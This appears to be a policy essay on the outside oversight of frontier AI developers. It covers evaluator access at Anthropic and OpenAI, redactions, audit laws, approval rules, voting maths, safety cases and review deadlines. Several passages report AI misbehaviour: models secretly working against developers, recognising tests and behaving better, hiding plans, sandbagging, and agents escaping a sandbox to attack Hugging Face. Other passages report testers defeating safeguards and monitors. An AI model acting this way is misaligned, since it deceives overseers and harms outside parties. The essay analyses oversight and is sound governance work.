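Anthropic's terms, announced on 15 October, divide evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-level access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

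Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes. The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for its competitors could leak the architecture, but Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason.

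It is reasonable to start new evaluators on a small task while they earn trust. But during this period the developer can block an unfavourable report and decide whether the evaluators get better access. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. Anthropic could remove SecureBio's incentive to be lenient by writing down in advance what it has to show, such as technical skill and good security, and disregarding the tone of its findings when making the decision.

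Anthropic compares its plan to the supervision of large banks, where regulators place resident examiners. It admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't decline its examiners, and they work for a regulator with power over the bank. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people are too few to audit a frontier developer, since reading the internal documents alone would take up most of their time. He is right if the goal is to audit the whole company, but six people can still check a few important claims thoroughly, as long as they choose the claims themselves.

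#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. Under the agreements it announced on 16 November:

- Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice. Among other things, it will test the claims that training did not encourage such behaviour and that models have not tried it during internal use.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
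- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models after their main training.
- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and the description supports him.

METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI make the closest comparison, because each has six people inside the company:

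| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims about models that might work against OpenAI |
| Duration | Open to further work | Four months |
| Material | Tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before others talk in substance |
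| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with no removal of a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to Amodei's pledge. OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge, since ordinary employees don't need the company's permission to talk to their colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Its caution would make sense for a short pilot, but not as a permanent arrangement.

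#### Employees who talk to assessors

The approved list matters most to an employee who has seen something wrong. If an engineer who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation, and many engineers would therefore keep quiet.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When the November terms came out, Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

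The NPR report on Boise State Public Radio's site contains no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals. Korbak's role is a natural reason to suspect a connection, but doesn't establish one. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals, and dismissed employees benefit from a flattering explanation. It would help to know which rule OpenAI accused the three of breaking, when it began investigating them, and whether it kept other people who had done the same thing.

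Whatever the reason, their former colleagues may now hesitate to help an outsider. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A public letter by evaluators, signed in September by more than 200 researchers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asks for protection against retaliation. A contract could meet both requests by letting any employee speak to the assessor alone and requiring someone outside management to review any dismissal of an employee who had done so in the previous year.

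### Who controls the report

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. One of them said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

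Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions.

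These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can give up its veto over a report and still remove so much evidence that nobody can check the conclusions.

#### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows the effect a broad right of redaction can have. Between mid-August and late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

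METR published this criticism two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so Anthropic let an assessor contradict it at a sensitive moment. But investors may have welcomed news of faster progress, and a finding that Claude was unsafe would have been a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to be contradicted.

The published version also contained much less than METR's original submission of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the terms of the project allowed it to redact anything. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could only describe its access, state that redactions existed, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

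The project began before the embedded arrangement, under which Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information. That should be an improvement, but it depends on what the categories cover. Anthropic considers details of its computing power and training commercially sensitive, and much of METR's November evidence concerned those subjects. If the categories include all such details, a future report could lose the same kind of evidence.

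#### OpenAI's attestation rule

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (which the parties call attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it could also keep the most useful thing an assessor hears out of the report. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored three warnings, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined but can't reveal the warnings unless it finds other proof. A better rule would give OpenAI ten days to correct the statement and then let Apollo publish it as one employee's account, with OpenAI's reply beside it.

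Some kinds of transparency are almost no burden to a developer. For example, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. But *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which ISED produced on behalf of the Canadian government, observes that evaluators' disclosure practices differ because their positions and interests differ. The contract should therefore require the assessor to state how much time it had, what it requested but did not receive, and how many redactions the developer made.

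### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers attacked the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities each time. Publishing the details before the companies had fixed the vulnerabilities would have helped anyone who wanted to get around the monitoring, and possibly a misbehaving model.

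Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar reason for the redactions in the November report. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the company's speed could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. That is a fair argument for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding figures that show only how fast Anthropic is moving, since competitors can't work out the methods from a growth rate.

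Assessors can also leak confidential information. Reuters reported that the companies feared evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. It also reported that they had discussed sending employees to watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

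Anthropic separates the six METR employees from their colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This seems better than stopping evaluators from working for two developers, since only a few organisations can do this work and it is more useful when they can compare companies. Sending an employee to watch would be the worst option, because staff would speak less freely.

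Apollo Research's principles support part of the developers' case. Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and accepts that some research could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But it refuses work that would misrepresent its results, so a redacted report must still give readers a true impression.

Testers got past Larkmoor's safeguards in 31 of 200 attempts. If Larkmoor removes the wording that worked from the report, readers still learn how often the safeguards failed. But if it also removes the number and leaves a sentence about "occasional bypasses", the report misleads them. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI redact the evidence behind a conclusion, so Apollo may have to judge in each case whether its explanation of what is missing is enough. An assessor should also have the right to withdraw its name from a report and say publicly that it has done so.

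A developer may have more than one reason for a redaction. ITPro reported that in the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents. A company facing such a lawsuit might honestly consider a passage a trade secret and also be glad that opposing lawyers can't read it. An outsider can't separate these motives, so the contract should name a third party to settle disputed redactions, such as a retired judge with technical advisers.

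Someone with the power to act on the full version still needs to read it. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, and the assessor should send it the report before management sees a draft. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information, including METR's unredacted report. Legislators could read it in private without giving competitors information they could use.

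### The White House accord and the word "independent"

The six companies that signed the 29 September accord each promised to monitor risks through internal controls. Under the accord, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work, internal teams deal with the problems these assessors find, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord's signatories left open who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore have its controls checked by a firm that helped design them, or have the firm check only a small part of them. A careless reader might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

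Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Schellman would probably gain customers if governments required accreditation, so her case for requiring it calls for some caution. Some of her other proposals deserve more trust because they would burden Schellman, which would have to publish its commercial relationships and submit to outside reviews of its work. The same caution applies to Krell, whose company works in AI security, and to Apollo Research, which argues that outsiders should routinely assess training runs and intends to offer such assessments itself. Their arguments may still be right. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model can fail to reveal that it has learned to hide its aims, and this would be true whoever did the assessments.

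OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, which may well be correct, since the accord doesn't rule them out. But Apollo's four claims and METR's study of one training run do not amount to an audit of OpenAI's safety controls. Readers of future compliance statements should ask which controls the assessors did not assess.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

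Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the accord by making yearly outside audits compulsory. A failed audit could embarrass a developer and draw the state's attention, but probably could not stop a release. American states had no established licence for AI auditors when Illinois passed the law, so the law's value will depend heavily on how strictly the state judges an auditor's skill and independence.

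Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed who approves the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw that designation. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that failed certification would have gone without that defence but could still have released its model. As in Gujarat, certifiers would have a reason to compete by being lenient if developers could choose among them and pay the one they preferred.

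AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have received complaints about their conduct. Enrolment makes it easier to trace an auditor who has misled the public, but unlike accreditation, it does not show that the auditor can test a frontier model. The bill did not set consequences for developers that failed an audit, leaving those to other laws.

Neither bill would have stopped developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. A legislature could do that by having the state draw the auditor's name from an approved list and pay the fee from a levy on all developers.

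### When a bad finding has to delay a release

Publishing a bad finding may not stop a release. OpenAI says that independent evaluations "supplement" its own under its Preparedness Framework, so its staff still decide what an outside result means for a launch. Anthropic gives METR the valuable right to publish, but METR can't hold back a model. If METR publishes its report three weeks after a launch, customers will already be using the model it warns about.

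Larkmoor could agree in its contract with the assessor to delay the launch if the assessor gets past the safeguards in more than 10 of 200 attempts and says so in writing. The launch would then wait until the board's safety committee had read the full report and replied, so the directors could not approve it without knowing about the failure. The assessor would not decide whether to release the model or need to weigh the commercial costs.

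Assessors make mistakes too, and a false alarm could cost Larkmoor several weeks of sales. Larkmoor could limit the loss by having a second assessor repeat the disputed tests during the wait. It should not choose either assessor, because a developer has even more reason to hire a lenient one when assessors can delay a launch.

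## Setting the rule for approval: evidence, thresholds, deadlines and votes

After Larkmoor's safety committee receives the assessor's report, it still has to decide whether the model may be released. If the members agree on a rule before they see the results, it is harder for a member who wants a particular outcome to adjust the standard to get it.

### Weighing benefit against harm

Let B be the public benefit of a release, L the loss if the model does serious harm, and p the chance that it does. A release is worth B − pL on average, and a refusal is worth zero. The committee should therefore approve the release if p < B/L.

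If Larkmoor's model would bring a benefit of 10 and could cause a loss of 1,000, in the same units, the limit is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

A member loyal to Larkmoor might also count the company's own gain. If she adds 15 to the benefit, she accepts a risk of up to 25/1,000, or 2.5 per cent, and so approves a model with a 1.5 per cent risk that she should block. Another member might want to please a government that dislikes Larkmoor. If he subtracts 8 for the trouble an approval would cause him, he accepts a risk of only 2/1,000, or 0.2 per cent, and blocks a model with a 0.5 per cent risk that he should approve.

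Neither has to admit to using a different limit, because p is only an estimate. If the testers put the risk at 2 per cent, the member loyal to Larkmoor can argue that it is 0.8 per cent and then apply the correct limit. To make this harder, the committee can have each member write down p, B and L separately before the discussion starts and before management says what it wants.

Honest members will also disagree about p, the probability that a release causes a disaster. Aviation regulators can count crashes over millions of flights, but there have been too few frontier releases to estimate the rate of disasters this way. If one member estimates 0.1 per cent and another 5 per cent, the average is 2.55 per cent and the committee should refuse, but that result depends almost entirely on one member's guess.

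The inequality also leaves out who is harmed and who benefits. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model, while Larkmoor's customers and shareholders benefit from it. The inequality treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10, but many people would rather take the certain loss. A committee can therefore reasonably set its limit below B/L for irreversible harms.

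The committee can also delay its decision to allow more testing. At a risk of 2 per cent, releasing Larkmoor's model now would lose 10 on average (10 − 20). Four more weeks of tests might reduce the benefit from 10 to 9.2 and catch a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time. If the tests never fail a safe model, a pass would lower the risk to about 0.6 per cent, and the committee could then approve the release. Waiting is worth about 3 on average, which is better than releasing the model now or refusing it permanently.

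### Counting the votes

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of fairly good judges can be right more often than any one of them, as long as they make their mistakes independently. If each of Larkmoor's five members spots a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three of them spot it is

10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.84, or 84 per cent.

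(The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which three or four members notice the danger.)

Now suppose that all five members vote as Larkmoor wishes 40 per cent of the time. The committee then catches 0.6 × 84 per cent, or about 50 per cent, of dangerous models, which is less than the 70 per cent a single honest member would catch alone.

A simple majority is also a poor rule when missing a dangerous model does far more harm than blocking a safe one. The table assumes that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and that each member wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe ones. It sets the harm from missing a dangerous model at 1,000 and the harm from blocking a safe one at 10.

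| Objections needed to block | Dangerous models caught | Safe models blocked | Cost per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% | 400 |
| 2 | 97% | 8% | 230 |
| 3 | 84% | 1% | 820 |
| 4 | 53% | Under 0.1% | 2,360 |
| 5 | 17% | Almost none | 4,160 |

With these figures, two objections should be enough to block a release. This rule has the lowest expected loss even if each member wrongly objects to 30 per cent of safe models.

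But under this rule, a hostile government that controls two of the five seats could block every model Larkmoor makes. A committee whose members depend mainly on the developer should let a minority block a release. If a government or party appoints some of the members, the number of objections needed to block a release should be higher than the number of seats it fills.

No voting rule helps much if all the members are loyal to the same side. When all five vote as Larkmoor wishes, nobody objects, so it makes no difference whether the rule requires two objections or three.

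### Two approvals, or a choice of three

A developer may also have to satisfy more than one body. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of screening projects. A hierarchy requires approval at every level, while a polyarchy requires only one approval, so a project rejected by one screener can be taken to another. Hierarchies approve fewer bad projects but reject more good ones.

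Suppose Larkmoor needs approval from both its board committee and a government agency, and each independently misses 30 per cent of dangerous models. Then 9 per cent of dangerous models (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If Larkmoor instead needs only one favourable report and can try three equally skilled assessors, the chance that at least one approves a dangerous model rises to 66 per cent (1 − 0.7^3). This can happen even if every assessor is honest, because Larkmoor can keep commissioning reports until it gets a favourable one and show the committee only that one.

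The committee can prevent this by making Larkmoor register each assessor before the tests begin and hand over every report, including unfinished ones. The members would then receive three reports together, two of them unfavourable.

Extra vetoes also block more safe models. If each body wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe models, two required approvals block 19 per cent, three block 27 per cent, and five block 41 per cent. Some of those models would have helped hospitals or repaired software, and their developers will press for exemptions from the whole process.

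#### When every reviewer reads the same evidence

These calculations assume that the bodies make mistakes independently, but they often won't, because they may read the same developer's summary or run the same tests. The model can also mislead all of them. Apollo Research (2026) warns about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would in use. A deceptive model with this ability could look harmless to every reviewer who relies on tests it can recognise.

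Suppose the shared evidence fails to reveal the danger in 20 per cent of dangerous models. Each body independently misses 12.5 per cent of the rest, so its total miss rate is still 30 per cent. But two bodies in a row now let through 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^2, or 21 per cent, of dangerous models, more than double the earlier 9 per cent. A third body lowers the figure only to 20 per cent. Under the values in the voting table, the harm from the extra safe models a third body blocks would slightly outweigh the benefit from the extra dangerous ones it catches.

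Larkmoor's committee has the same limit. Even with 50 members, it couldn't catch more than 80 per cent of dangerous models, because the evidence would show nothing wrong with the rest.

Whoever designs the process should therefore find another source of evidence before adding another veto. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, writes that outside assessors can bring "methodological independence". At Larkmoor, the committee could interview engineers in private, the agency could run tests the developer has never seen, and an outside assessor could study what happens inside the model as it works. Each body should reach its conclusion before hearing the others', or the later ones may trust the first.

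### Who has to prove what

Larkmoor's testers check whether its model could help design a dangerous virus, and the results are inconclusive. If the rule is a fixed threshold, the launch goes ahead, because a reviewer who wants to stop it has to show that the model has crossed the threshold. If the rule requires a safety case, Larkmoor can't launch until it shows that the model is safe enough.

Fixed thresholds are easier to apply consistently across companies, which gives some protection against political favouritism. But someone has to anticipate a danger and find a way to measure it before a threshold can be set. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including being measurable. When it revised its framework in 2025, it put models that deliberately underperform in tests, undermine safeguards or act on their own over long periods into "research categories", which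 have no thresholds yet. The misbehaviour that has since caused OpenAI the most trouble is closer to these categories than to biological weapons.

Thresholds also go out of date. According to Free Press Journal, much of the framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 dated from 2023.

#### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and expects a full one to run to hundreds of pages. Its researchers doubt that anyone can guarantee safety mathematically, but they would like a safety case to end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A committee could then compare that limit with B/L.

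A small safety case for giving Larkmoor's model to three banks might rest on these claims:

1. Only named bank staff can reach the model.
2. Its filters stop those staff from using it to write working attacks on other companies.
3. If a filter fails, Larkmoor notices and cuts off access within an hour.

Larkmoor would have to support each claim with evidence, such as access records or the results of attempted attacks. If each of the three claims independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.95^3, or about 86 per cent. With ten such claims, the chance falls to about 60 per cent. A long argument that needs every claim to hold can therefore be weak even when each claim is well supported. A good argument relies on safeguards that back each other up, so that one false claim doesn't defeat it.

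The argument also holds only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). To offer the model to the public later, Larkmoor would need a new safety case, because the claim about named bank staff would no longer be true.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, doubts that these methods yet work for advanced AI. An engineer normally begins by drawing a boundary between the system and its surroundings, then states the conditions in which the system will operate. If the boundary is too small, the safety case misses dangers the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. This boundary is hard to draw for an AI agent that can write code and look for new tools. Long thinks that drawing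 it properly requires first answering open scientific questions about how such systems behave.

This is a good reason to distrust a confident safety case for a very capable model, but it doesn't make fixed thresholds safer, because a developer that can't define the boundaries of its system probably can't list all the capabilities worth testing either.

Safety cases are also easier for a government to abuse. Officials who want to keep Larkmoor's model off the market can reject each version of the argument and ask for more proof, without claiming that the model is dangerous. A rule should require reviewers to say which claim failed and what evidence would satisfy them. It should also stop them from adding demands later unless new facts come to light.

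#### OpenAI's September document

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs combine the two approaches. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the technical measures. Developers would track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition would block further progress. The automatic graders that reward a model during training would not see its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans. Developers would also keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, could alter.

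According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which staff describe beforehand how a run could go wrong, and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. These three approvals may be a weaker filter than three independent ones, because the approvers all work for OpenAI, probably read the same documents, and may all want the run to continue. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management. The board would include people who don't report to the chief executive, and the engineers would know things that are left out of summaries.

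thezvi's more basic objection is that the document works through a list of known risks, so a danger missing from the list may get no attention. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or release. Still, an oversight body could ask for the pre-mortems from a run that went wrong and see whether anyone had predicted the problem.

Two months later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability level. They would base the levels on several tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

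Perplexity is a poor choice for an outside check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If only the developer can measure whether its model has reached a threshold, the developer decides when the duty to prove safety begins. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

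#### When the evidence is missing

An approval rule has to specify what happens if a test fails to run, gives an unclear result or doesn't exist. Otherwise management will usually decide what to do, under pressure from the launch date.

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted two sensible defaults. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. For its more capable models, staff alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

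The rule about alerts is the stronger of the two because it sets a time limit and specifies what staff should do when they don't know. The rule about the training run doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and OpenAI itself decided when to restart.

An oversight body should also ask why evidence is missing. If Larkmoor could have supplied a test result and didn't, the committee should assume the result was bad, because otherwise Larkmoor will gain by withholding bad results. If no good test exists, Larkmoor isn't to blame, but the committee still can't assume there is no danger. It could approve a release to a few customers who agree to close monitoring, and use what it learns to decide whether to approve a public release.

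### What deadlines do to reviewers

Reviewers need time to get more evidence, and many rules limit that time. Since the fee programme began, the US Food and Drug Administration has promised to decide on most new drugs by a set date, though no law forces it to meet its targets. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the targets at the time of a 2008 study were ten months for 90 per cent of new drugs and six months for priority drugs.

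Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn carried out that study, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that approvals piled up in the two months before a deadline, and they compared the drugs approved then with drugs approved at other times. For the drugs approved just before a deadline:

- the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high;
- the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high;
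- the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate for withdrawals was very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they had found no statistically significant difference in their own analysis. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction but stood by their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other political scientists again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

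The criticism matters because the original numbers depend on so few withdrawals that a few wrong dates could change them a lot. Differences between the drugs could also explain the pattern. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, and they might have caused more trouble even with another year of review. The studies give good reason to think that deadlines can lead to worse decisions, but the 5.5 figure is too uncertain to apply to AI.

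#### Thirty days, then release

A late review embarrasses the FDA, but the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the June 2026 order, the developer can release the model after the government has had 30 days of access, even if testing is unfinished.

If government testers see Larkmoor's model do something alarming on day 26 and need ten days to repeat the test, they would finish six days after an FDA-style 30-day deadline. Under the order, Larkmoor could release the model on day 30, before the testers knew whether the result was real. Testers who expect this may skip slower tests, even though those could be the most likely to find an unusual danger.

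The models whose reviews miss the deadline probably won't be typical either. Suppose testers review 90 of 100 models within 30 days, and the risk of serious harm is 0.5 per cent for each of those models and 5 per cent for each of the other ten. The expected number of serious harms is then 0.45 from the 90 reviewed models and 0.5 from the other ten, so a tenth of the models carry more than half the risk.

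A developer can also deliberately use up the time. If the testers ask Larkmoor a question on day 5 and Larkmoor answers on day 24, it hasn't refused to cooperate, but the testers have lost 19 days.

Removing the deadline would again let officials delay a model forever because they dislike its maker. A better rule would pause the review period while the developer owes the agency an answer, and let the agency extend the review once if it names the unfinished test. When the extension ends, a judge could decide within a fixed time whether the model stays on hold. Neither the developer nor the agency would then gain by letting the deadline pass.

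### Reviewing a release may be too late

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during internal testing of an unreleased model (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Hundreds of agents took part, and Altman called it OpenAI's most severe incident to date (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*).

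A perfect review before release would not have prevented the attack, because no release was under review. The same was true in September, when another model got onto the internet during training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI also sees risks in developing and testing models internally, and believes they grow as the models become more capable.

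Under the approval inequality, a model can reach the whole risk limit for its release before anyone asks the committee for approval. If a model runs inside Larkmoor for five months with a 0.2 per cent chance of serious harm each month, the total risk is about 1 per cent, which equals the limit.

Some of OpenAI's written rules still focus on release. Its legally required *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight.

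#### What earlier action could have done

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false. If they couldn't, they could have used OpenAI's new "Control Room", which ITHome reports can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

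That result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the incident, so it knew what kind of escape the system had to catch. The September incident is a fairer test because the new system had to detect something that hadn't happened before. It flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. The model still reached the internet, however, and both accounts come from OpenAI.

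Better detection solves only part of the problem, because somebody still has to act on the alert. OpenAI's responders saw warning signs in June but did not stop the test. Pausing first by default may therefore matter more than the extra speed.

#### Why the release review is still needed

Earlier reviews have to be selective, because an oversight body can't approve everything a developer's researchers do. A large company starts many experiments a day, most of them harmless, and a committee that had to approve each one would either stop the research or sign without reading. A developer could fairly object to such a requirement, but the objection doesn't rule out selective reviews.

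Release also creates dangers that internal use doesn't, because millions of strangers may try to misuse the model. Monitoring inside a company can't show how criminals will behave once they have the model, so an early review can't replace the review before release.

OpenAI has long argued that it learns about new dangers by releasing models step by step and correcting what goes wrong. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier launches before he quit, objects that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against any one mistake. Learning from failures is reasonable as long as they stay small and the company can repair them. The Hugging Face attack came closer to the kind Robinson fears, since the victim was another company that had not agreed to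 take part in the test.

#### When to review

The UK's AI Security Institute suggests testing whenever the risk may have grown enough to matter, both during training and after release. It would test a model that beats the previous best on general measures of ability, and test again after a big update, a new tool such as web search, or an outside discovery that lets users get more out of it. For a body with a veto, this suggests four points at which a developer must come back for approval:

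1. Before the largest training runs begin or resume, when the body checks the sandbox, the monitoring and who can stop the run.
2. Before staff can connect the model to the internet or to the company's own code and messages.
3. Before anyone outside the company can use it.
4. Before any later change that gives it new abilities or removes a safeguard.

Developers will worry about showing outsiders their training methods. Apollo Research argues that an outside assessor can study the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion about the risk. Apollo thinks this will work only if these reviews become normal across the industry, because assessors need to learn from several developers. A company that accepts reviews of its training when its competitors don't is also at a disadvantage. Requiring the first two reviews by law would remove that disadvantage.

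## Judging independence from a body's past decisions

Once a body has reviewed a few models, outsiders can judge its independence by its decisions as well as its rules. Here, a body is captive if it nearly always decides the way the party it depends on wants. A decision is strong evidence of independence or capture only if an independent body and a captive one would probably have decided differently.

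### What approvals and refusals are worth

Suppose an independent committee refuses 20 per cent of risky submissions, while a committee captive to the developer refuses 1 per cent. An observer who knows nothing else about Larkmoor's committee gives even odds to the two possibilities. The committee then approves ten risky models in a row. An independent committee would do this with probability 0.8^10, or 0.107, and a captive one with probability 0.99^10, or 0.904. The probability that the committee is independent falls to

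0.107 / (0.107 + 0.904) = 0.11, or 11 per cent.

If the observer had instead seen a single refusal and nothing else, the probability would have risen to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or 95 per cent.

| Record on risky models | Probability that the committee is independent |
|---|---|
| One approval | 45% |
| Ten approvals | 11% |
| One refusal | 95% |
| Nine approvals and one refusal | 75% |

With these figures, one refusal offsets about 14 approvals.

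The result depends heavily on how risky the submissions were. If an independent committee would have refused only 5 per cent of them, ten approvals lower the probability to 40 per cent rather than 11. The calculation also treats each approval as separate evidence. If Larkmoor submitted ten small variations of one model, the observer should count the ten approvals as one decision.

A body's past decisions are also evidence mostly about the members who made them. OpenAI's board showed in November 2023 that it could defy the chief executive, but most of its members left within days, so that decision is weak evidence of their successors' independence.

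### When a refusal proves little

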